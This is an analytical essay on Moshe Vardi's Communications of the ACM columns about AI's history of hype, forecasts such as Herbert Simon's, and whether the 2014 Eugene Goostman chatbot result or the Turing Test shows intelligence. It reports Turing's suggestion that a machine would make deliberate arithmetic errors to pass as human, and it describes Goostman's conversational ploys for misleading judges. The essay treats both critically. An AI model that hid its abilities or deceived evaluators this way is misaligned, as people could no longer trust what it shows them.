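# Moshe Vardi's Communications of the ACM columns on AI's history, AI hype and the Turing Test

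## Vardi's columns and Turing's question

Moshe Vardi is a logician and computer scientist at Rice University. From 2008 to 2017 he was editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, the main magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He devoted two of his editor's letters, the one-page opinion columns that open the magazine, to the history and testing of artificial intelligence (AI): "Artificial Intelligence: Past and Future" in January 2012 and "Would Turing Have Passed the Turing Test?" in September 2014. In the first, he reviewed the field's uneven history and asked what we can conclude from it about the future. In the second, he asked whether a machine shows intelligence by passing for a human in conversation.

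Vardi's 2012 column in Communications of the ACM starts with the May 1997 rematch in which the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Many people considered this a triumph for AI, but Vardi recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of the field who had given it its name, was rather dismissive. To play at that level, the machine did many millions of times more computing than a human player does, and McCarthy took this as a sign of how little researchers understood about intelligence. It is therefore not obvious how to count such a success when judging the field's prospects.

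Vardi's 2014 column in Communications of the ACM was prompted by a competition that the University of Reading organised on June 7 of that year, sixty years after Alan Turing's death. One-third of the judges took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human, and the press reported that a machine had passed the Turing Test. Others disputed the claim. Vardi thought the dispute missed the real question of whether the test is an important indicator of machine intelligence at all. He pointed out that Turing himself was highly eccentric and quite possibly would have failed it, though nobody doubts that he was intelligent.

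### Why Vardi began to write about AI

Vardi joined Rice in 1993, and Rice University's *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016) describes his field as the application of logic to computer science, along with databases, complexity theory and methods for checking that hardware and software do what their designers intended. He came to the subject of AI from this work, not from building chess machines or chatbots. His *Ten Years at the Helm of Communications of the ACM* counts his decade as editor from January 2007, when he took on the job of rebuilding a magazine that many ACM members had stopped caring about. The new version came out in July 2008. He stepped down on June 30, 2017, by which time circulation had grown to nearly 100,000, according to Rice University's *Moshe Vardi wins ACM Presidential Award* (2017). He was addressing the whole computing profession, most of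 which did not work on AI.

In *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi*, an interview by Vardi and Barbara Steffen published in 2025, Vardi dates his intense interest in AI to 2011. He told Steffen that Deep Blue's victory was remarkable but that people had expected it for many years, whereas "Watson was a surprise."

In 2011 Watson, an IBM question-answering system, defeated two champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz that rewards a wide knowledge of history and popular culture. A computer scientist might understandably have found this less predictable than the chess result. Chess has a small set of exact rules, and progress at it had been steady and visible. Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in 1996, and IBM's team doubled the hardware's performance for the rematch, according to the Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion*. Quiz clues, by contrast, are written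 in ordinary English, with its jokes and allusions, and there is no set list of what a contestant may need to know.

In Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell judged that even a scaled-up Watson would not have humanlike intelligence, and David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, said he had only wanted to solve a task. Vardi's reaction is compatible with both remarks. He concluded that AI might be closer than he and his colleagues had thought, but not that Watson understood anything. He grew more worried as he considered the consequences. By October 2012, in an article also published as Nextgov's *The consequences of machine intelligence* (2012), he was asking what humans will do if machines can do almost any work that humans can. In 2016 he expected machines to reach that point within 30 years.

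This recollection comes from more than a decade later and may simplify the events, but the dates fit, since the first column appeared within a year of Watson's win. McCarthy's death in 2011 may also have prompted the column. The January 2012 issue carried an article on him, which dblp's *Communications of the ACM, Volume 55* (2012) lists at pages 28 and 29, with Vardi's letter on page 5.

Vardi's worry about consequences also affects how he reads Turing. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence Past and Present*, Vardi (2023) notes that Turing hoped machines would one day compete with people in every purely intellectual field, and complains that Turing did not discuss what this would do to society. This is a little harsh, because Turing did mention the fear that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, though only to dismiss it, remarking that people who felt this fear needed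 consolation more than refutation.

### The Imitation Game

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and abandoned it within a paragraph. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed common usage, one would have to settle the question with an opinion poll, which Turing called absurd. He therefore replaced the question with one he considered closely related and much less ambiguous.

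The new question concerns a parlour game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room and an interrogator (C) sits in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, and asks them questions to work out which is the woman. They type their replies so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, he might claim that it is shingled, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same words.

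Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as when the players are a man and a woman. He was comparing two error rates and set no percentage for the machine to reach. For example, if interrogators pick the wrong player in 40 games out of 100 when a man is pretending, a machine that fools them in about 40 games out of 100 plays as well as he does. Later in the paper, Turing gave B's part to a man. The usual modern version of the game just asks the interrogator to tell the machine from the human.

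Besides hiding the voice, typed conversation separated intellectual abilities from physical ones, so that nobody would penalise a machine for lacking a face, and it let the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and answers the sum with 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but he later explained that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal it as a machine. The game can therefore reward a player for hiding an ability, which is odd for a measure of intelligence.

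Turing saw that the game was unfair to machines. A machine could lose because its way of thinking was very different from a person's, even if what it did deserved to be called thinking. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that nobody would need to worry about it if a machine could play the game satisfactorily. Success in the game is therefore evidence of intelligence, but failure is not much evidence either way.

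Vardi reads the game more strictly. In his 2014 column, he describes Turing as having defined intelligence operationally, by observable behavior, so that a machine is intelligent if it acts intelligently, whatever goes on inside it. Vardi also likens Turing's approach to a falsification test. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must run the risk of failing some test, and Vardi would treat "this machine is intelligent" as such a claim. He thinks the approach is sound but the choice of this game is arbitrary. The comparison with Popper fits poorly with Turing's concession that an intelligent machine might fail the game, because failing a falsification test refutes the claim.

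Turing and Vardi are closer on the question "Can machines think?" than the column's tone might suggest. Turing thought it too meaningless to deserve discussion. Vardi does not find it useful either, because some philosophers hold that thinking is an essentially human activity, and he would have preferred Turing to ask whether machines can act intelligently. Turing had asked nearly that in a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery". Vardi's 2023 slides quote its opening, where Turing proposed to investigate whether machinery can show intelligent behaviour. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces the first, restricted form of the Imitation Game to the report's closing paragraphs. The game seems to have begun as Turing's way of making Vardi's preferred question precise.

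### How 70 percent became 30 percent

The figure behind the 2014 headlines comes from a later part of Turing's paper, after he had argued that digital computers are universal. He meant that one such computer, given enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states. He could therefore ask whether somebody could program a single, sufficiently large computer to play the game well, instead of asking about every conceivable machine.

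Turing believed that in about fifty years, programmers would have computers playing the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to store about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes), about 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer of his day.

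The rest is subtraction. If *p* is the chance of a right identification, the chance of a wrong one is 1 − *p*, and

*p* ≤ 0.70 means that 1 − *p* ≥ 0.30.

Vardi gives the forecast in this second form, that by 2000 it would be possible to fool an average interrogator with a probability of at least 30 percent. The arithmetic is right, but his summary omits the second human player, which obscures what the number measures. An interrogator who must say which of two players is the machine, and who cannot tell them apart, will be right half the time by guessing. At 70 percent, he is still right more than twice as often as he is wrong, so a machine that only just fulfilled Turing's forecast would be some way from indistinguishable.

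The larger change was that the number went from a forecast to a pass mark. Turing was predicting how likely an average interrogator would be to make the wrong identification by a certain date. In 2014 the number was applied to a particular program before a particular panel, and the program passed because a third of the judges is more than 30 percent. Vardi likewise writes that the prediction "led to the claim that Goostman passed".

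Turing gave little support for this. He introduced the forecast as his own belief, and a few lines later defended publishing conjectures as long as the writer makes clear which statements are conjectures and which are proved facts. He had also considered trying the game at once with a number of interrogators and recording how often they were right, but set the idea aside because his question was about imaginable computers, not existing ones. The organisers' number does have some basis. Turing wrote of machines playing "so well" that interrogators would be right only 70 percent of the time, so the figure reflects what he regarded as a good showing. But he never wrote that a machine that reaches that figure is intelligent, and the only standard he attached to the game itself was the comparison with a human pretender.

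Vardi's slides instead quote a second forecast Turing made in the same passage. Turing believed that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

### The vocabulary of AI's ups and downs

Vardi's 2012 column draws on forecasts like these. People who argue about them use the term "hype cycle" for a run of inflated promises about a technology followed by disappointment. In his slides, Vardi dates the first one in AI to 1958, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple device for recognising images. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the invention to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Single-layer perceptrons turned out to have limited power, and by Vardi's account the first AI winter followed. An AI winter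 is a period when funding for AI and belief in it fall because researchers have not delivered what they or their admirers promised. Vardi places a second one in the 1990s and 2000s.

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. McCarthy's version was "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI". Schaefer (2012), a reader of the magazine, quoted this line to Vardi in a letter in *From Syntax to Semantics for AI*, two months after the 2012 column. The effect makes AI's record hard to judge, because people reclassify its successes as ordinary software but still count its failures.

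Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early neural network, a program (or, in his later version, a machine) made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighting some connections more than others, and passes on a result. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example after example, until the network's answers improve. Neural networks disappointed people more than once before about 2010. By Vardi's account, better training methods, better designs, faster chips and much larger data sets then brought them past human performance on some tasks.

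A large language model is a very large neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes which words are likely to come next, and it can produce whole answers by repeating this step. Present chatbots, including ChatGPT, are based on such models. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, eight years after Vardi's column on the Turing Test. The models surprised Vardi, as Watson had. He told Steffen that researchers had simply scaled up some models, which at a certain point began to generate human-like text, and that two years earlier he would not have guessed this would happen so soon.

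## Does AI's record of failed promises count against it?

By 2012, people had been forecasting intelligent machines for more than sixty years, and many of their predicted dates had passed. Vardi concluded that the pioneers had been wrong about the timing but right about where AI was going, although it would also have been reasonable to give the next forecast little trust.

He argued this at length in the October 2012 essay that Nextgov also carried. He wrote that Turing had been too optimistic about the timeline, but that AI's "inexorable progress over the past 50 years" suggested that Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, was right to say that machines will be capable of doing any work a man can do. Vardi did not expect this very soon, but he believed that by 2045 machines would be able to do a very significant fraction of human work, if not all of it. He therefore wanted people to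 take seriously the question of whether the future needs us, which he drew from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had warned in *Wired* in 2000 that new technologies might make humans an endangered species. The January column seems to have raised the same question, because Schaefer, who objected that programs only follow rules, also addressed "whether the future still needs computer scientists" in his reply.

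Vardi gave no calculation for 2045. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the same year for the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, though Vardi considered Kurzweil's followers not quite mainstream. Vardi described 2045 as merely a generation away, which is probably the best way to read the date.

Vardi did offer evidence that AI's doubters get things wrong too. He recalled in *The Future of Work*, a Communications of the ACM blog post written about ten years later, that economists in 2004 thought computers were unlikely to take over driving in the near future. In 2005, a Stanford vehicle won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US military research agency's race for driverless vehicles, by covering more than 100 miles of desert trail that it had not rehearsed. This is a fair point, and lists of AI's failed predictions tend to omit such cases. But Vardi allowed another 30 years before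 human driving would become quaint or even illegal. That is about 40 years after the race, which leaves time for many disappointments.

### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Vardi dates Simon's remark to 1956 and quotes it as "machines will be capable ... of doing any work a man can do." The ellipsis replaces "within twenty years", which changes a failed forecast into a claim about what machines will eventually do, which no delay could refute. Vardi admits in the same sentence that Turing's timeline was too optimistic, but the essay doesn't tell readers that Simon had set a deadline.

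The date is doubtful as well. The sentence appears in Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which collects essays going back to 1960. The computing historian Thomas Haigh dates a similar prediction to 1960 in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), though in his paraphrase Simon allowed only a decade. Simon's twenty years ended in 1980 or 1985, depending on the starting date. Both are long before Vardi wrote, so the date matters little to his argument. The missing words matter more, because restoring them makes Simon an example of the problem rather than support for Vardi's view.

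Vardi's confidence in Simon varied. In the 2012 essay, he wrote that AI's progress suggests Simon "was right". In the blog post, Simon was "probably right", and in a lecture abstract on a University of Nottingham site, Simon "may have been right", which is the easiest of the three claims to defend.

Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* goes back to the original predictions of Simon and other early optimists. In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Deep Blue did beat Kasparov, but 40 years after the talk, four times as long as Simon had allowed. Simon also made the much larger claim that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does, but he gave no explicit date for it. In 1959 the mathematician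 I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is between 13 and 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989.

Historians and practitioners disagree about how typical these men were. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *History of artificial intelligence* (2019), many attendees of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, predicted a machine as intelligent as a human within a generation. Coefficient Giving says the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but thinks people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. In *John McCarthy*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer blames the worst over-promising on people outside the field. Simon doesn't fit this explanation well, since he was as much of an insider as anyone. Still, a few memorable quotations can't establish what most researchers expected, and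 Simon's is memorable partly because it was so bold.

### What failed in each cycle

In his 2023 slides, Vardi arranges the field's history into waves, and it helps to look at what exactly failed in each of them. The first wave was Rosenblatt's perceptron, whose limits are easy to prove. Take a single perceptron unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It switches on if their weighted sum, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose we want it to switch on when exactly one input is 1. The weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

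- *w*₁ > *t*, so that the first input alone switches it on
- *w*₂ > *t*, so that the second input alone does too
- 0 ≤ *t*, so that it stays off when both inputs are 0
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*, so that it stays off when both are 1

Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum also exceeds *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any that work. Adding a second layer solves the problem. One unit detects "at least one input", another detects "both inputs", and a third switches on when the first is on and the second is off. The proof therefore ruled out single-layer networks but not neural networks in general, although researchers at the time had no good method for training the deeper ones.

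Vardi's next wave is symbolic AI, whose rise and fall he dates from 1960 to 1990. Its programs used explicit symbols and rules written by people. His examples include Joseph Weizenbaum's conversational program ELIZA (1966), Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1969), which followed typed instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks, and MYCIN (1975), which advised doctors on infections. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build Fifth Generation computers. These were to combine massively parallel hardware with logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives the answers. At about the same time, two papers by the physicist John Hopfield helped revive neural networks. By Vardi's account, neither the Japanese project nor the networks delivered, and the second AI winter followed. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers,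 ended it around 2010.

The first winter fits badly into this chronology. If it followed the perceptron, it coincided with much of the best-known work in symbolic AI, and with Turing Awards, computing's highest honour, for four AI researchers between 1969 and 1975. Neural networks may have had a winter, but AI as a whole doesn't seem to have had one. A Medley of Potpourri gives the more usual account, in which the British and US governments stopped funding undirected AI research in 1973, after criticism by the mathematician James Lighthill and pressure from Congress. Haigh rejects this account too, arguing in a December 2023 column, "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", that the AI community grew steadily during the 1970s. He does accept Vardi's second winter, in the 1990s and early 2000s.

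The AI winters are poor evidence that technical work had stopped. Vardi's slides list "continuing development of Machine Learning" under the second winter, and the methods that succeeded after 2010 came out of that work. This supports his claim that progress continued, but "AI's progress" rather loosely describes several research programmes, some of which did stop.

### The lily pond

Vardi opens the same slides with a puzzle. A lily in a pond doubles in size every day and covers the whole pond after 30 days. How long does it take to cover half? The tempting answer is 15 days, and the right one is 29. If we work backwards from full cover, the fraction covered on day *n* is

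2^(*n* − 30).

The covered share of the pond is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent, on day 20 and 1/32, or about 3 percent, on day 25. A passerby on day 25 sees a nearly clear pond, although five-sixths of the time has gone.

Vardi doesn't state the lesson, but it is easy to infer in a lecture about AI. When a technology grows in this way, we should expect decades with little to show even if success is near, so a disappointing record is weak evidence against it.

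It is hard to know whether AI grows in this way. In the puzzle, we know that the lily doubles daily and will keep doing so, and we know the size of the pond. Nobody knows either of these things about AI. On day 20, a lily that will stall at 1 percent looks exactly like one that will cover the whole pond. The comparison also works only if we can measure AI's progress as a single quantity.

Some estimates from the time of Vardi's first column show how much depends on this. In *AI Progress Estimate*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson collected researchers' views of how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in about twenty years. Murray Shanahan put knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts in a form that programs can reason with, at 10 percent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, the remaining 90 percent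 would take another 180 years. If progress doubles at regular intervals, 10 percent is less than four doublings from the end. The lack of noticeable acceleration counts against the lily comparison, because a lily that doubles daily adds twice as much each day as the day before.

In October 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that research on natural language had come 20 percent of the way in her twenty years in the field. At that pace the rest would have taken 80 years, but ChatGPT appeared nine years later. ChatGPT did not achieve everything that remained, but assuming a constant pace was clearly a bad way to predict progress. Progress also seems to vary between areas of AI. Wendy Hall's estimate for computer-assisted training was less than 1 percent, while Boi Faltings said that programs for solving systems of constraints had passed human ability twenty years earlier.

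### The brain as proof

Vardi's materialism leads him to think human-level AI may be possible despite the record of failed promises. If it were impossible, no growth rate would help. In his interview with Steffen, he describes the brain as a biological machine that evolution has had billions of years to refine. He therefore takes every human being as proof that human-level intelligence can exist in "a relatively small box", and he "wouldn't bet against" people achieving the same with non-biological technology.

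The first part of this argument is strong if one accepts materialism, because the brain is a physical object with human intelligence, so such objects are physically possible. The step from brains to computers is less secure. Somebody could agree that the brain is a machine and still suspect that living tissue does something silicon can't. Vardi bets otherwise but doesn't prove it. He also compares AI with flight, where engineers took inspiration from birds but succeeded with fixed wings and engines. The comparison is useful for a reason he does not mention, which is that people had always known from birds that flight was possible, but nobody could have worked out from a bird when the first aeroplane would fly.

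The argument from the brain gives no date either. In Vardi and Steffen, Vardi says we don't understand human intelligence well enough to predict when machines will reach it. He is sceptical of people who expect this to happen once a model has 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He is more cautious here than in his forecast for 2045, perhaps because ChatGPT had just arrived much sooner than he expected.

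### Haigh's case for disappointment

Haigh looks at much the same events as Vardi but finds no inexorable progress in them. He calls disappointment the main theme of AI's history up to the 2010s, apart from a brief boom in the 1980s in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Methods that impressed people on toy problems in the laboratory failed on practical ones.

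One general reason this kept happening is that many early programs looked for a solution by trying out sequences of steps. If there are 10 options at each step, a three-step problem has 1,000 possible sequences and a twenty-step problem has 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Programmers can prune the search with rules of thumb, but a method that works well on the small problem may still be useless on the large one. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) lists early programs that played checkers, proved theorems in geometry and solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests. These were real results, but poor evidence about harder tasks. Haigh remembers that when he was a student in the early 1990s, the database techniques in his courses were simplified versions of methods that worked on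 real problems, whereas the AI search techniques would have failed in real use.

He also discounts the milestones that impressed Vardi. In his view, programmers mastered chess with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks, and IBM lost billions trying to turn Watson's quiz victory into a healthcare business. Vardi would probably accept much of the point about chess, since he opened his 2012 column with a similar complaint from McCarthy. Watson is a harder case for him because its victory persuaded him that AI might be close.

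One reply to Haigh is the AI effect. Meyer gives the example of garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs, which was once advanced AI and now helps keep smartphones from freezing. But useful by-products don't show that the field was getting closer to human intelligence, and Vardi needs evidence of that to support his forecast.

Haigh's most damaging point for Vardi is that "artificial intelligence" is a brand that people have attached to an arbitrary collection of technologies. The successes of the 2010s came from machine learning researchers, many of whom had avoided the label because they associated it with failed ideas. If Haigh is right, both the failure of hand-written rules and the fifty years of "progress" are weak evidence about whether neural networks will succeed, because for most of those years other people were working on other technologies.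 A forecast for neural networks has to rest mainly on how they have performed.

Haigh granted that chatbots exceeded expectations in one application after another, but he doubted that they could reason. He tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning a car from 1/3 to 2/3. ChatGPT explained this well. Haigh then wrote six variants, each changing a word or two so that switching no longer helped. In one, the host opened a door and revealed the car. ChatGPT advised switching in all six. This is good evidence that the system was following a familiar text, but it concerns a chatbot of the GPT-4 period, and AI systems have changed a great deal since.

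### Paid work and falling shares

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to what Vardi forecast, because it measures work. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

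The score rose about 16-fold in 13 months. If the growth was exponential, the score doubled roughly every three months, and the agents of October 2025 were at about day 25 in Vardi's pond. But a straight line of about 3 percentage points a month fits the two scores just as well, and no score can keep doubling past 100 percent. The index also covers only projects a freelancer can do remotely, so it leaves out nursing, plumbing and most other physical work.

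Even with those limits, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI's past failures make such forecasts foolish. Completing 41.3 percent of a varied set of paid projects is arguably a significant fraction of that kind of work, 19 years before Vardi's date of 2045. His forecast now looks cautious for work done at a computer, though whether it will hold for manual work remains open.

Investors were losing confidence at the same time. On November 5, 2026, four days before Anthropic released its score, the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to "AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months..." (The Next Web, November 2026). Reuters (November 2026), in "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and political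 resistance to data centers. None of these worries was about what the systems can do. Investor confidence can evidently fall in the same week that capability rises, which is another reason not to read the AI winters as a record of technical failure.

AI's progress may not stay separate from people's belief in it for long. Haigh notes that governments paid for most AI research in the twentieth century, while investors pay for it now. Training GPT-4 alone reportedly cost more than $100 million. Machine learning survived the second AI winter partly because a university group could do useful work cheaply. A laboratory that needs billions of dollars for its next model is more vulnerable to a loss of belief, so the progress that seemed inexorable to Vardi in 2012 now depends more on continued funding.

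## Did the 2014 chatbot result show intelligence?

Vardi's 2014 column discussed a competition whose organisers claimed that a machine had done what Turing forecast, about 14 years late. Vardi did not think the machine was intelligent, and the organisers later denied that a pass means human-level intelligence. He and the organisers disagreed mostly about whether the test is worth passing.

### Ten judges out of thirty

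Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran the experiment at the Royal Society in London on June 6 and 7, 2014, with 30 judges, 30 hidden humans and five chatbots. Warwick and Shah explain in *Can machines think?* (2015) that each judge carried out five tests, one with each chatbot, for a total of 150 tests, 30 per chatbot. In each test, the judge typed to a human and a chatbot on a split screen for five minutes, knowing that one of the two was a machine. The judge then marked each as human, machine or unsure.

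Eugene Goostman's programmers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. Judges did not identify it as a machine in 10 of its 30 tests, or 33.3 percent. Elbot scored 27 percent, JFred 20, Ultra Hal 13 and Cleverbot 7.

With only 30 tests, luck matters a great deal. A 95 percent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from roughly 19 to 51 percent. If two of the ten misled judges had recognised Goostman, it would have scored 8/30, or 26.7 percent, the same as Elbot and below the 30 percent threshold. Picking out the best of five chatbots also makes a high score by luck more likely.

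Only six judges marked Goostman as human, so Vardi's column, like many headlines, was too generous in saying that it had convinced a third of the judges. That third included four judges who were unsure, which Warwick and Shah counted as a failure to identify the machine. Of the six who marked Goostman as human, four also marked the real human as human, although they knew that one of the pair had to be a machine, and only two got the pair the wrong way round.

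We can estimate how often the judges would have picked Goostman as the human if they had been forced to choose. Three of the 30 judges rated Goostman more human than the person, 20 rated the person more human, and seven rated them the same. Splitting the ties evenly gives Goostman 6.5 wins out of 30, or about 22 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected if the judges had tossed coins. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that a machine passes only when judges do no better than chance.

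In the ten transcripts, Goostman asked every judge where they were from and asked most of them about their jobs. When one judge opened with "greeting!", it answered "Calm down, please", and that judge ended up unsure whether it was human. Warwick and Shah thought Goostman did well because it dominated conversations, while many of the hidden humans gave short, dull answers. The conversations were also short. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who served as a judge, told Shieber that a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each partner.

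### The organisers' defence

Shah and Warwick replied to Vardi in an April 2015 letter in Communications of the ACM's *Human or Machine?*. They complained that he had relied on a blog post by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had no first-hand experience of the experiment and had seen none of its conversations. They had warned the judges that the hidden human might be a child or a non-native speaker of English. They also thought a 13-year-old character fit Turing's ideas, because he had suggested simulating a child's mind instead of an adult's.

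The appeal to Turing's child is weak. Turing wanted to build a simple mind and educate it into an adult one, whereas Goostman's age gave it an excuse for bad grammar and ignorance. Warwick and Shah partly answer this by noting that Goostman did not reveal the basis of its character in most of the ten conversations. One judge took it for an adult native speaker.

The organisers had better support in Turing's 1952 statement that a machine would pass if it fooled "a considerable portion of a jury" of people who were not experts on machines. A third of a jury is arguably a considerable portion, and here Turing was talking about passing, not forecasting. So the organisers had some basis for a pass mark below 50 percent, although Turing gave no number.

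Even so, Warwick and Shah insist in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015) that the test "never was and never will be" a test for human-level intelligence. One of their examples is a conversation at the Royal Society in which a technical fault kept Cleverbot silent. The judge gave a verdict of unsure, which counted in the machine's favour. They conclude that a machine could pass by saying nothing, and that it would be ridiculous to call a switched-off computer intelligent. The argument is good, but it also undermines their own scoring, because four of Goostman's ten points came from unsure judges.

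Shieber retells a similar joke that John McCarthy made decades earlier. After reading about a program that imitated a paranoid patient, McCarthy said he had a cheaper one that modelled infantile autism. It needed only an electric typewriter, which sat and hummed no matter what anyone typed. The joke works because a programmer who can choose whom to imitate can pick someone the judge expects very little from.

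Kevin Korb, writing in The Conversation in June 2014, agreed with critics that humanlike intelligence requires engaging with the real world, which the test does not examine. But he believed that passing a genuine Turing Test would be a major achievement, enough to launch the technological singularity. He did not count Goostman's result as a genuine pass, and noted that programs imitating people with limited knowledge or a limited range of behaviour fool their audience more easily.

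### Passing the unintelligent and failing the intelligent

Vardi accepted Turing's general approach of judging a machine by what it does. But in Communications of the ACM he objected to the choice of the imitation game, which he called arbitrary and philosophically the weakest part of Turing's paper. "Arbitrary" is a little strong, since Turing gave reasons for using typed conversation, though Turing said much less about why an intelligent machine should have to imitate a human.

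Vardi first pointed to the chatbots themselves, which he wrote, citing Marcus, "excel more in quirkiness than in intelligence". Marcus's *What Comes After the Turing Test?* (2014) describes a 2012 analysis of Goostman that listed "ploys" such as changing the subject, asking questions and adding some humour. Marcus could see how an untrained judge might be fooled, but thought the illusion wore off quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried Goostman, and Shieber reproduces part of their conversation. When asked how many legs a camel has, Goostman said something between two and four, maybe three, and it gave the same answer for an ant.

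Warwick and Shah object that people who talk to a chatbot online already know what it is, whereas a judge has to find out. Their warning about hindsight is fair, but a judge at the Royal Society could also have asked about the camel, and the answer would have been just as revealing.

Vardi also argued that some intelligent beings would fail the test. He could easily imagine Mr. Spock, the logical character in *Star Trek*, doing badly at it, and he doubted that Turing would have passed. Failing an intelligent being is a different error from passing Goostman, and it does less harm to Turing's position, because Turing had conceded that an intelligent machine might lose. It would be a problem only for someone who took failure to show a lack of intelligence, as in Vardi's reading.

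Turing is a less convincing example than Spock. Vardi mentioned a 2003 paper in which Henry O'Connell and Michael Fitzgerald concluded that Turing had Asperger syndrome, then the medical name for one form of autism. Vardi put "diagnosis" in quotation marks and told readers not to take it too seriously. He was right to be cautious, because Turing had died in 1954 and could not be examined. Even if Turing was autistic, that would not have made him sound like a machine.

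Without the diagnosis, the example depends on Turing's eccentricity, which puts Vardi's two arguments in tension. If quirky remarks help a chatbot seem human, it isn't clear why they would make Turing seem like a machine.

The Royal Society results support Vardi's general point much better than Turing does. Judges marked the real human as a machine in five of Goostman's 30 tests, though presumably all five people were intelligent. One judge asked a woman how many left hands she had, and she replied that she had the same number as right hands. The judge decided she was definitely a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation.

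### Too hard or too easy?

Vardi had two allies who wanted to drop the test for nearly opposite reasons. The cognitive scientist Robert French thought it was too hard, because an interrogator can always ask about things that people know only because they have bodies. Vardi quoted with approval French's 2012 article in Communications of the ACM. French's example was to put your palms together, fold down the middle fingers until their knuckles touch, and then try to separate each of the other pairs. The ring fingers won't move apart. Anyone with hands can discover this in seconds, but knowing it has nothing to do with intelligence. French thought it hopeless to ban such questions. He expected no machine to pass in the foreseeable future and did not think this mattered.

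*On the Significance of Turing's Test*, a letter by the software engineer David Parnas responding to Vardi's column, argues that the test is too easy. Parnas points to Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions and adding stock phrases. He says that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA to show that passing the test was trivial, and that nobody who examined the code would call the program intelligent.

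Parnas's argument creates a problem for Vardi because it depends on looking inside the program, while Vardi accepted an operational definition of intelligence, on which only behavior counts. Someone with that view has to show that ELIZA behaves unintelligently, which takes only a few questions, and then explain why the judges did not ask them.

French and Parnas can both be right if the Turing Test's difficulty depends on the interrogator. A careless interrogator may accept ELIZA, while a determined one may catch a very capable machine with a question about fingers. But if the difficulty varies this much, the test is a poor measure of the machine.

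### Large language models pass

Chatbots based on large language models soon surpassed the 2014 score. More than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that players who were paired with a bot correctly identified it only 60 percent of the time.

That game had one hidden partner, so players could not compare a bot with a person directly. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported results from the harder version, which has two hidden partners. The final paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), describes 1,023 games played by 126 students and 158 paid online participants. An interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then had to say which was the human, with no "unsure" option.

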